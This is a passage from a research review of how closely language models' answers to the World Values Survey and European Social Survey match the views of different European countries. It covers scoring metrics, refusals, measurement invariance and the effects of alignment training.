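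The lowest possible score is above zero and depends on the scale. When a person and a model choose opposite ends, they score 0.09 on an eleven-point scale and 0.20 on a five-point scale, so a score of 0.6 does not mean 60 per cent agreement. The score also ignores direction. If the model answers 6 on the eleven-point scale, it scores 0.73 against both a respondent who says 9 and one who says 3, although its answer indicates too little trust in the first case and too much in the second.

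A bigger problem with comparing averages is that a model can match a country's mean while being far from everyone's answer. If half the people in a country answer 0 and half answer 10, the mean is 5. A model that always answers 5 matches this mean exactly but is five points away from every person's answer. The table compares this model with one that always answers 0 and one that answers 0 in half its runs and 10 in the rest. The last two columns use the measures of distance between distributions explained below.

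| Model's answers | Gap between means | Average alignment score | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Always 0 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 5 |
| Half 0, half 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0 |

In a population divided like this, every possible answer is on average five points away from people's actual answers. All three models therefore get an alignment score of 0.55, including the one that reproduces the population's answers perfectly.

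### Comparing distributions

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the share of people who gave each answer, p, with the model's share, q. It first averages the two, m = (p + q)/2, and then adds up over all the answers:

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Jian and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the divergence, whereas *CultureBank* (2024) subtracts its square root, known as the Jensen–Shannon distance, from 1. A divergence of 0.25 therefore gives an accuracy of 0.75 under the first definition and 0.50 under the second, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which definition each paper uses.

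The formula treats answers as unordered labels. If everyone in a country says 3, a model that always says 4 gets a divergence of 1, and so does a model that always says 10. Wasserstein distance corrects this by using the order of the scale:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, G(k) is the same share for the model, and the sum runs over the points of the scale. The result is the average number of points people's answers would have to move to match the model's. The distance is 1 for the model that answers 4 and 7 for the model that answers 10. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026), Santurkar and colleagues applied this measure to 1,498 Pew questions in 2023. The measure treats every step on the scale as equally large, which is doubtful for labels such as "very" and "fairly" important, and it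 makes no sense for unordered answers such as a choice of religion.

The most common fault in models is giving too narrow a range of answers, and neither distance alone shows whether this caused a bad result. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) therefore also reports the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. A ratio well below 1 means the simulated citizens are too much alike.

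A model can match the survey results on every question and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't. A simulated Poland might have the right share of weekly churchgoers and the right share of supporters of legal abortion, but the wrong share of people who are both. Kumagae and Kaneko tested for this with 100 WVS questions and 2,594 American respondents. Within groups of similar people, they measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, then divided a high percentile of these distances by the same percentile of the distances between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulated people were as good as a second human sample. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer at random from the human distribution, independently of the person's other answers, did better, at 1.16. More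 capable models matched or beat that score in some settings, but none did as well as a statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between questions.

### Comparing country averages

Researchers who want to know whether a model can tell countries apart often correlate the averages. With x for a country's average in the survey and y for its average according to the model, the correlation is

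r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all countries. Suppose three countries have real averages of 3, 5 and 7 on the trust question, and the model gives 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is three points too high for the least trusting country and has almost erased the differences. Lin's concordance coefficient, which also penalises errors in level and spread, is 0.13.

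Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used both measures on simulated respondents from the 30 countries of ESS Round 11. For the better of two small models, errors in level and spread removed 87 per cent of the agreement that its correlations would have allowed. Wang also shows that pooling questions can inflate a correlation. The median correlation for a single question was 0.44, but the correlation across the averages for all 42 questions together was 0.82. Pooling rewards a model for giving bigger numbers on a 0–10 scale than on a 1–5 scale, which requires no knowledge of any country. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports correlations of 0.73 for Gemini and 0.70 for Claude across the 27 EU countries on one index, but cautions that these are not evidence that the levels are correct.

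On the cultural map, the usual measure is the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's:

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) standardised the averages of 88 countries on the ten items, extracted the two main dimensions along which the countries vary, and rescaled these to the published map with x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01. They then put the model's answers through the same calculation to find its point on the map. Because each axis combines several items, errors can cancel out. A model that overstates trust in Bulgaria but understates happiness could still end up in the right place. The map also uses only averages, so the fault in the model that always answers 5 would not appear on it.

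The points are also unstable. When Nguyen and Ahmad made the prompt friendly or combative instead of neutral, one model, Mistral-7B, moved by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between real countries. Across the twelve models they tested, the variation from random sampling and rewording was larger than the differences between models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. A claim that a chatbot is closer to Estonia than to Latvia would need to rest on many prompts to be credible.

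### Refusals and safe middle answers

In the test by Wightman and colleagues, the rate at which models refused to answer ranged from 0.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused every time, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place Llama 3.1-8B on the map because it refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt they tried. Leaving out such questions makes the countries look more alike, and makes it easier for a model to seem accurate for all of them. On homosexuality, for example, Czechs and Russians were 45 points apart in Pew's 2019 survey.

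Requiring a number reduces refusals, but it produces an opinion that users may never see. In conversation, a model asked about abortion might describe several positions without choosing one. Libovický points out that surveys assume people's answers reflect how they behave, and that nothing guarantees this for models. For example, a model could endorse gender equality on a scale and still write stories in which women do all the cooking.

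A model can also score well by always choosing the middle of the scale. Suppose a population is spread evenly over the trust scale, with one-eleventh of people at each point from 0 to 10. A model that always answers 5, and so shows no discernible opinion, has an average alignment score of 0.75, while a randomly chosen member of the population, compared with the others, averages only 0.67.

A model's tendency to choose middle answers may affect published rankings. Wightman and colleagues found this tendency in Mistral Large and the two Claude Opus models. These three also had the highest overall scores, from 0.70 to 0.75, while the GPT models scored below 0.60. To see how far answering style could explain differences between groups of people, they also scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. It scored higher for some groups than others, but these differences did not account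 for the main patterns. The check matters for Central and Eastern Europe because people there are less inclined than westerners to choose "very" on many questions, so a model that merely avoids extremes may appear to represent them well.

### Written reasoning and repeated answers

Libovický's experiment shows how much the results depend on the way researchers obtain a model's answers. He put the WVS questions in English, German and Czech to four small models, Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, and compared the replies with survey data from Czechia, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Iran and China. In one version the model gave only a number, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first. He also compared greedy decoding with sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next piece of text, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling picks each piece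 at random according to its probability, so answers vary between runs.

One measure is the mean squared difference between the model's answers and a country's averages, after rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1. By this measure, Czechs are 0.024 from Germans and 0.044 from Iranians. When asked in English to answer with only a number, Mistral was 0.114 from the Czechs with greedy decoding and 0.051 with sampling. When it wrote out its reasoning, the distance with sampling fell to 0.030, not much more than the distance between Czechs and Germans. With greedy decoding it rose to 0.187, which is about four times the distance between Czechs and Iranians and puts the model farther from the Czechs than any other country in the test.

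Sampling brought all four models closer to the American averages, whether or not they reasoned first. If averaging many answers pulls a model towards the middle of the scale, part of that gain may come from scoring that favours safe answers near the middle. Written reasoning had less consistent effects. It helped Mistral and Llama when combined with sampling, but it nearly doubled EuroLLM's distance from the Czechs, from 0.068 to 0.126.

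Libovický also examined whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. In many countries, for example, people who want a larger role for religion are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for the survey and across runs for the model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The distance between one country and another ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. It was 1.62 for Mistral with reasoning and sampling, the combination that came closest to the American averages. Its simulated respondents were much more consistent in their opinions than Americans are.

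He recommends written reasoning, several measures and at least 100 sampled answers per question, whereas most earlier studies used one to ten. His models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but newer models also vary. In the 20 runs by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 per cent of questions, and DeepSeek V4 on only 15 per cent. When they recalculated the results with different random selections of these runs, the models' overall scores changed noticeably, but the differences between groups of people stayed about the same. A finding that a model fits one country better than another is therefore more dependable than its score for either.

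### Published surveys in the training data

A model may have learned the questionnaire, or its results, from its training text. Wightman and colleagues chose the ESS partly because so much has been written about the WVS, including its use in testing models. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. One was the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to the imaginary people it describes. The ESS includes a 21-question version.

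Han and colleagues blanked out the key word in each item and asked the models to supply it. GPT-5 did so correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 39 per cent for all models. The researchers also told the models to aim for a given score. GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points per item, compared with about two for random answers. A model that has learned a questionnaire this well can produce whatever profile its training favours.

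A model can know the survey questions without knowing how Serbs answered them, and Han and colleagues did not test whether models knew the answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 had memorised the answers to questions about population statistics, and found none. Both are small models, and larger ones can memorise more.

Whether memorised results are a problem depends on the purpose. Memorised published findings help someone who wants a description of Polish attitudes. But if a model has memorised a survey's results, a good score on that survey is little evidence of how the model would do in Turkmenistan, where there is no survey to memorise, or on opinions that have changed since the last wave. Using the ESS reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it, because the Round 11 data came out in 2024 and one of the models that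 Wightman and colleagues tested dates from April 2026. A better test would be to record models' predictions for ESS Round 12 or the new WVS and EVS waves before the results appear.

### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

All these formulas measure gaps between answers, which people usually interpret as gaps between attitudes. That interpretation requires measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in different countries. Survey methodologists often describe an answer as τ + λη + ε, where η is the person's underlying attitude, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is the country's starting point on the scale, and ε is random error.

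A set of questions has configural invariance if the same questions belong together in every country. It has metric invariance if the loadings (λ) are also equal across countries, which lets researchers compare how the attitude relates to age or income. To compare national averages, they also need equal intercepts (τ), which is called scalar invariance. Without scalar invariance, a Bulgarian and a Swede with identical attitudes would give different answers, and a model that matched the Swede would appear to misrepresent Bulgarians.

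Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found that the WVS value scales lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This is a serious objection for a region where many countries are poorer or less democratic than those democracies. The ESS has a better record, since Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) found metric invariance for its personal-value questions in a study of 20 countries. But according to *Measurement Invariance*, a methods text, they also showed that the averages may not be comparable across all countries. Alignment scores compare levels, so metric invariance alone does not justify them. Wightman and colleagues nevertheless cite both studies as signs that the concepts are stable enough across their 30 countries, which include Ukraine, Serbia and Montenegro.

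Comparing fewer countries can be safer. Cieciuch and Davidov tested the Portrait Values Questionnaire on 1,204 people in Poland and Germany. In the full 40-question version, which is longer than the ESS version, nine of the ten values reached partial scalar invariance, meaning that enough questions had the same starting point to compare averages. The exception was stimulation, the taste for novelty and excitement.

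Welzel and colleagues replied in 2021 that failed invariance tests are inconclusive and have no practical consequences. They liken a value index to a price index, in which the researcher chooses the items, so the items need not move together in the same way everywhere. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) objects that they give this view too little theoretical support. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, notes that a simple index of this kind assumes equal scales and reference points across nations, which the critics doubt.

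The objection matters less when the task is only to predict answers. If Romanians give an average of 7.3 on a trust scale, a model that predicts 7.3 is right about the survey, whatever Romanians mean by the number. The objection matters more for default answers, where the claim is that a model's values resemble those of one nation more than another's. Separately, Wang found that models ranked countries backwards on some questions when the prompt did not say what the ends of the scale meant.

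Even the simply worded trust question can cause problems, because "most people" may bring different people to mind. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, used WVS questions about trust in specific groups, such as neighbours and foreigners, to work out whom respondents meant. In 41 of 51 countries they mainly meant people outside their own circle, which supports the usual interpretation. But respondents in rich countries had a wider range of people in mind, and correcting for this greatly changed some countries' positions. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked respondents whom they had been thinking of, and those who had thought of people they knew were much more likely to express trust. Such differences may partly explain why Romanians rank near the bottom of Europe on the WVS and EVS question but at the top on Eurostat's. A model has no neighbours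 or relatives to think of, so it is unclear which of the two Romanian results its answer should be compared with.

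## Which Europeans models resemble when no country is named

Among the 30 countries in ESS Round 11, Swedes come closest to the default answers of current commercial models, and Bulgarians are furthest away. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models with all 50,116 respondents, using English prompts that did not tell the models whose opinion to give. The models come from OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Mistral Medium 3.5 counts twice because it was tested at two levels of reasoning effort.

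Some models score higher than others regardless of the respondents' country, so the researchers subtracted each model's average score for all respondents from its average for each country, then averaged the differences across the ten models. By this measure, Sweden and Bulgaria differ by 0.0896. Because the alignment score divides distance by the number of answer options, that is about one point on a 0–10 question, or a little under half a point on a question with five options.

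The models resemble Swedes most, but not closely. The ten models' overall scores average 0.64, which on a 0–10 question would put the typical respondent nearly four points from the typical model. Even Swedes must be about three points away or more.

### Where the post-socialist countries fall

Twelve of the 30 countries are post-socialist: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Serbia, Montenegro, Bulgaria and Ukraine. Wightman and colleagues report that Scandinavian and central European countries do comparatively well in the ranking and "some Balkan and Baltic countries" do worst. Every Balkan or Baltic country in the sample except Greece is post-socialist, so the lowest-ranked countries are largely post-socialist.

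It is less clear how closely models resemble people in the rest of the bloc. The researchers do not define "Central European", which could mean Poland and Hungary or Austria and Switzerland. One of their robustness checks evened out the countries' demographic make-up and left out about a quarter of the respondents. In that check, Montenegro and Slovakia appear to rank below Italy, while Croatia and Poland appear to rank above Italy but below Belgium and Germany. If that order is right, the former bloc overlaps with southern Europe and does not form a group of its own.

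The low Baltic scores suggest that religion does not explain everything, since none of the three Baltic states is an Orthodox country and Estonia is largely secular. A model with secular defaults might suit Czechs much better than Romanians, but the ESS comparison cannot confirm this because its sample lacks Czechia, Romania and Russia.

### Religion, education and income

Wightman and colleagues also compared groups of people across all 30 countries, using 15 personal characteristics. The widest gap was between religious denominations, with Protestants scoring 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Muslims had the lowest score of any group, 0.035 below the average. Catholics scored lower than Protestants, and religious people in general scored lower than people without a religion. The gap between denominations is only slightly more than half the gap between Sweden and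 Bulgaria.

Scores rise with education and income. There is a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and those with a doctorate. People who feel most comfortable on their household's income scored 0.0385 higher than those who feel least comfortable, and people whose families had money troubles in their childhood scored lower than those whose families had none.

The researchers suspect that questions about gender equality and homosexuality explain much of the religious pattern, because most models either refuse them or answer in favour of equal rights. Three of the 47 questions concern gay men and lesbians, and each has five answer options. If Bulgarians were two points further than Swedes from a model's answer on all three, which is conceivable given how far apart they were on homosexuality in Pew's 2019 survey, those questions alone would account for almost 0.03 of the gap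 between the countries, or nearly a third. The true contribution may be smaller, since some of these questions may be among the eight that the researchers dropped.

The choice of questions also limits the result. Twenty-one of the 47 questions are the short personal descriptions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and most of the others concern trust, climate change, gender roles and European integration. Only one is about whether the government should reduce income differences, and none is about belief in God or private ownership of business. Bulgaria's last place is therefore weak evidence about how well models reflect Bulgarian views on religion or the market.

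### People or countries

Bulgaria is poorer than Sweden and mostly Orthodox, with very few Protestants. Its low score could simply reflect its demographics. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents (inverse propensity weighting).

They first trained a statistical model to estimate, from the 15 characteristics, how likely a person with a given profile is to live in each country. They then weighted each respondent in inverse proportion to the estimate for that respondent's own country. A Bulgarian whose profile is common in Europe but rare in Bulgaria, such as a Protestant with a doctorate and a comfortable income, would count for much more, while someone with a typically Bulgarian profile would count for less. The weighting is meant to give every country roughly the same mix of people as the whole sample. If the mix of people caused the differences between countries,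 those differences should then shrink.

The country averages moved only slightly closer together. Their standard deviation fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest initial spread, which fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Mistral Large had the largest proportional drop, about 15 per cent. For six of the ten models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

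The test accounts for religion less well than for education or income. Reweighting can make the few Protestants in an Orthodox country count for more, but it cannot add people the survey never interviewed, and the largest remaining imbalances were in religious denomination. Bulgaria's lower income and education are therefore unlikely to explain its score, but its religious make-up might explain part of it.

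The researchers also predicted each person's alignment score and tested the predictions on held-out respondents. Country alone explained 7.3 per cent of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 per cent for the other models. All 15 characteristics together explained about as much. Country and characteristics combined explained between 27.8 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7). More than half of the variation is therefore between people who share a country and have similar recorded characteristics.

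How much country matters depends heavily on the questions. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, has 21 items covering abstract qualities such as loyalty to friends or a taste for adventure. On these items, country explained a much smaller share of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country still explained far more than personal characteristics did.

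A plausible reason is that Bulgarians and Swedes disagree less about loyalty to friends than about whether gay couples should adopt. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions partly captures a country's political climate and media. They do not treat either set as the right one, since two people with the same abstract values can hold opposite opinions on practical matters. But for most of the models, the distance from Bulgaria seems to come more from opinions on concrete issues than from what people say they want from life.

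### Earlier models on the cultural map

Sweden and its neighbours also came out well in older tests that used different surveys and a different measure. Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the cultural map among 107 countries and territories. For the four newer models, they report these distances on the map:

| Model | Nearest | Farthest | Average distance to all countries |
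|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14, Libya 5.04, Ghana 4.99 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19, Moldova 4.17, Tunisia 4.11 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34, Libya 4.22, Tunisia 4.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10, Libya 4.00, Ghana 3.95 | 2.42 |

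Moldova was almost as far from GPT-4 as Jordan was, although the Moldovan answers must come from an older survey wave. All five models leaned towards self-expression values rather than survival values. They varied more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were relatively secular and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional. A secular model like GPT-4o could therefore be close to the typical post-socialist country on that axis but far from it on the survival/self-expression axis.

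In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared the distribution of a Claude model's responses with cross-national survey results. Ziaei (2026) notes in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* that the model's answers were most similar to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries.

Newer tests show the same pattern in models from other developers. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their twelve models on the map, and all ten, including four from China, fell in the self-expression half. GPT-4o and three others always rated homosexuality 10, the highest score on the scale of how justifiable it is. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told five models with publicly available weights to answer as members of 234 occupations, such as nurses or accountants. For most occupational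 fields, the answers stayed on the self-expression side, with a dense cluster around Protestant Europe. Construction, repair, logistics and law enforcement were among the few fields where the answers moved towards the boundary with Orthodox Europe.

A model can be close to the views of a region without matching those of any one country in it. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's scores were similar across the six countries it matched best, although those countries differed somewhat from one another. They conclude that the model reflects an average across countries.

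### Training text or alignment training

Models may lean this way because of their training text or their alignment training. The education pattern in the ESS comparison fits both explanations, because educated people write much of the text online and, in many projects, also provide the example answers and ratings used in alignment training.

Tao and colleagues suggest that human raters' own values could have moved OpenAI's models away from the countries on the map, and that rewards based on written rules could then have reversed some of that shift. GPT-3 was on average 2.39 units from the countries. GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training added human feedback, was 3.35 units away and noticeably more secular. The distance fell with GPT-4, whose training also used rule-based rewards. But OpenAI changed more than the feedback between these models and has disclosed little about the later ones, so comparing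 them cannot show whether the guess is right.

Comparing the same model before and after alignment training is a better test. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) did this for four small chat models built from Llama 2 and Mistral. It used 245 questions with survey answers from seven countries to measure whether training increased a model's agreement with Americans more than its agreement with people elsewhere. All the training procedures increased agreement with Americans relative to Jordanians, Chinese and Nigerians, but changed it little relative to Germans, Brazilians and Australians.

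The same study also tested Starling's reward model, a separate program that scores answers during training and so steers the chatbot towards the kind it scores highly. The reward model gave higher scores to a chatbot that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to come from the Middle East or Africa. On questions about countries collected from Reddit, it rated 99.4 per cent of other countries more negatively than the United States. The chatbot trained with it did not seem to pick up this bias, so a biased reward model is not enough to prove that the finished chatbot has the same bias.

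Ziaei tested a newer and much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, at each stage of the training that turned it into Tulu 3. He gave the models profiles of real WVS respondents from 12 countries and compared how widely the simulated and real answers varied. Before alignment training, the model's answers varied more than people's did, with a standard deviation 1.22 times as large. After the first stage, training on example answers, the ratio fell to 0.59. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Later stages, including training on preferences between answers, did little to restore the variety.

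The loss was also uneven across countries. In the untrained model, the ratio was nearly the same for five rich Western countries (1.21) and seven others (1.22). After the first stage, it was 0.81 for the Western group and 0.43 for the rest. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the example answers, before raters compare any replies. The evidence about default answers is indirect, because the models were simulating people with known profiles. Still, a model that has learned to give one standard answer will match the populations where that answer is common.

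Training can also shift opinions directly. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used only English party manifestos to train two models to favour more left-wing or right-wing views. The models' opinions moved almost equally in four other languages. The direction of such a shift depends on who supplies the training material. Weeber and colleagues also cite Santurkar and colleagues' finding that instruction-trained models lean further left than models without that training. Santurkar's team suspected that this lean came from the crowdworkers who write the training examples, who tend to be young, well educated and liberal.

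Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the composition of the training text explains the Western lean. If it did, models trained heavily on Chinese should sit closer to China, but the three Qwen models they tested stayed on the self-expression side. They also tested AceGPT, which had additional training on Arabic text. It refused to answer the question about national pride, so it could not be properly placed on the map. Using the middle of the scale for the missing answer would put AceGPT nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. Nguyen and Ahmad do not count this as a valid position, so their test gives no sound basis for saying that any of the models resembles Eastern Europeans.

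The Chinese and Arabic examples are not decisive either. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones. GPT-4 supplied the feedback for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues tested, and some of the example answers came from conversations with ChatGPT. Any developer who does this may pass on the older model's opinions along with its helpfulness, whatever the language of the pretraining text. That would also help explain why the rankings of European countries look similar for American, French and Chinese models.

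Alignment training very probably adds to the Western lean, but its share of Bulgaria's distance from the models is unknown. Neither Ryan and colleagues nor Ziaei included any post-socialist country except Germany, where easterners are a small minority of respondents. To measure that share, researchers would have to put the ESS questions to the same model before and after each training stage and compare its answers with those of Bulgarians and Swedes each time.

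### What a default answer can show

If a chatbot answers 6 when asked whether most people can be trusted, and Bulgarians average 4, it has not misdescribed Bulgarians, because the question was not about them. Wightman's results do not show whether the chatbot would misdescribe Bulgarians if someone asked about them.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked four recent models 101 World Values Survey questions, covering 13 countries including Russia. The models answered with no country named, for a user from a given country, in the role of someone from that country, and as forecasters of what people there would say. The framing often changed the answers substantially, which suggests that a model's default answer is a poor guide to what it would say about Russians.

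Distance from a population is not always a fault either. One ESS question is whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. A model that agrees with climate scientists will be further from a sceptical population than from a convinced one, and moving it closer to the sceptics would make it worse. Whether distance is a fault can also depend on the model's purpose, as an example from Ziaei shows. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o answered "never" for every simulated respondent, including Kenyans, whose real average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. That answer is plainly wrong as a simulation of Kenyans, but few people would want to change it as the model's default.

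The gap matters more when advice depends on local conditions, as it does for the Georgian deciding whether to report an official who wants a bribe. If the survey scores predict the quality of advice, people with less education or money in every country would be more likely to get poor advice.

That is a big assumption, because models need not behave as their survey answers suggest. The ESS prompts also differed from ordinary use in having no hidden developer instructions or earlier conversation, either of which might reveal where a user lives. A more direct test would ask Bulgarians and Swedes to rate the same advice, written by a model given no information about its readers.

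## What models answer when asked about a named country

Wang built a silicon sample for each of the 30 countries in ESS Round 11. He drew 685 real respondents at random from each country, the number available in the smallest national sample, and turned each person's record into a short English paragraph with up to 20 details, including gender, age, region, education, income and left–right position. A model then answered 42 survey questions as that person, or predicted what the person would answer.

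The two models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, are small, date from 2024, and are much weaker than today's leading systems. Wang ran them on a university computing cluster and requested 34.6 million answers across 43 versions of the experiment. Few researchers could afford that many answers from a leading commercial model, but results from small models may not hold for large ones.

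Some evidence suggests that model size matters less for this task than for most. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, ranging from one with four billion parameters to GPT-5.4. When the prompt only named a country, larger models were not clearly more accurate than smaller ones.

### What the country's name contributes

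For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the 30 real country averages and the 30 simulated ones. His main measure is the median of these correlations. He also varied the contents of the prompt to find out where the correlation comes from. The figures below are for Qwen, the better of the two models, answering in the first person.

| Details in the prompt | Median correlation with real country averages |
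|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country name only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country name | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 details | 0.44 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |

Given only gender, age and birth year, the model could not rank countries at all. Adding one sentence, such as "I live in Germany", raised the median to 0.52, and the country name alone did just as well. The full profile did slightly worse, at 0.44. Two identical runs typically differed by 0.06 on a question, so this drop is probably real.

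Wang next grouped the remaining details into blocks, such as household composition or political identity. He tested each block twice, by adding it to a profile with only the basic details and the country, and by removing it from the full profile. No block produced a consistent gain. The block with education, occupation and income made the ranking worse, and household income alone caused nearly all of that loss. Including income worsened the results even for questions about how respondents feel about money.

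The full profile still reached 0.34 without the country's name because its other details contain clues to the country. Education systems and marriage patterns differ between countries, and a simple classifier could identify the country from such a profile 29 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by guessing.

In another version, Wang gave every respondent the wrong country, so a Bulgarian's profile might begin by placing the person in Finland. On questions where a higher number means more of what the question asks about, the correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. A wrong name lowered the correlation more than a missing one, which means the model responds to the particular country named and not merely to the presence of a country. The answers given under a wrong name correlated hardly any better with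 the named countries than with the real ones.

Naming the country also did not make the simulated individuals match the real ones. Within a country, the median correlation between a person's real and simulated answers was at most 0.03 for both models and both kinds of prompt. A simple regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.21. When Wang repeated one run, 95 per cent of the variation among a country's simulated respondents was random. The simulated answers also varied too little, with a standard deviation about 0.6 times that of the real answers. A sample of 685 Bulgarians simulated this way therefore provides little more than a single estimate for Bulgaria with random variation added.

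### Bulgaria and Finland

Wang also compared each country's 42 real averages with its 42 simulated ones. Finland had the highest correlation, 0.91, and Bulgaria the lowest, 0.69. Pooling questions with different scales inflates the correlation, so 0.69 indicates a weaker match than it seems to. Wang considers the range of correlations too narrow to identify which countries the model simulates reliably, although the ranking was almost the same with Llama.

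The simulated averages were too high in all 30 countries, and the average error in level was also largest in Bulgaria, at 1.40 scale points, compared with 0.36 in Finland. Much of this is probably because the model's answers vary too little between countries. On a typical question, its country averages were only 28 per cent as spread out as the real ones. Seventeen of the 42 questions ask about trust, satisfaction or happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that gives every country fairly high numbers on these will be furthest off where people give low ones. Someone who used these answers to study Bulgaria would probably conclude that Bulgarians are more trusting and content than they are.

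Bulgaria's results are better on other measures. When Wang rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1 and ignored the direction of errors, the average error was between 0.16 and 0.22 in every country, and several western European countries moved into the less accurate group. The upward bias also does not divide clearly between East and West. Bulgaria also came last when Wightman and colleagues compared countries with models' default answers, but both studies use the same survey round and some of the same questions, so the second result adds less evidence than an independent survey would. More support comes from Jian and colleagues, who found in 59 countries that models simulate richer populations more accurately.

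Moldova is the only post-socialist country among the ten that Abels and colleagues studied. Across the ten, naming the country moved the models' answers towards its real position on the cultural map, but never far enough. The simulated answers also varied much less than real ones. These models had the same two faults as those Wang tested, although they were newer and often much larger.

### Trust, gay rights and the direction of the scale

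How well the model ranked countries depended heavily on the question. It did best on trust in institutions, with a correlation of 0.82 for trust in the police and close to 0.80 for parliament and the legal system. It also did well on questions about well-being. The correlation was above 0.5 for 20 of the 42 questions and above 0.7 for nine.

On eleven questions, the model tended to rank countries in reverse order. The correlation was most negative, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, followed by −0.73 on whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model portrays Europe's most conservative societies as its most accepting.

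The response scale explains this result. On these ESS questions, 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", so a higher number means less acceptance. Human respondents see a card with these labels. Wang's standard prompt included a shortened question and the range "1-5", but not the labels.

Suppose Swedes average 1.5 on the first question and Bulgarians 3.5. A model that treats 5 as full agreement might answer 4.5 for Sweden and 3.5 for Bulgaria. It correctly ranks Swedes as more accepting, but its correlation with the survey is negative. Reversing the model's numbers would turn −0.82 into 0.82, as good as the result for the police.

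Ten of the eleven backward rankings were on questions whose scale runs this way, including those on health, household income and safety after dark. The exception was the question on European unification (−0.23), whose scale has no natural high end.

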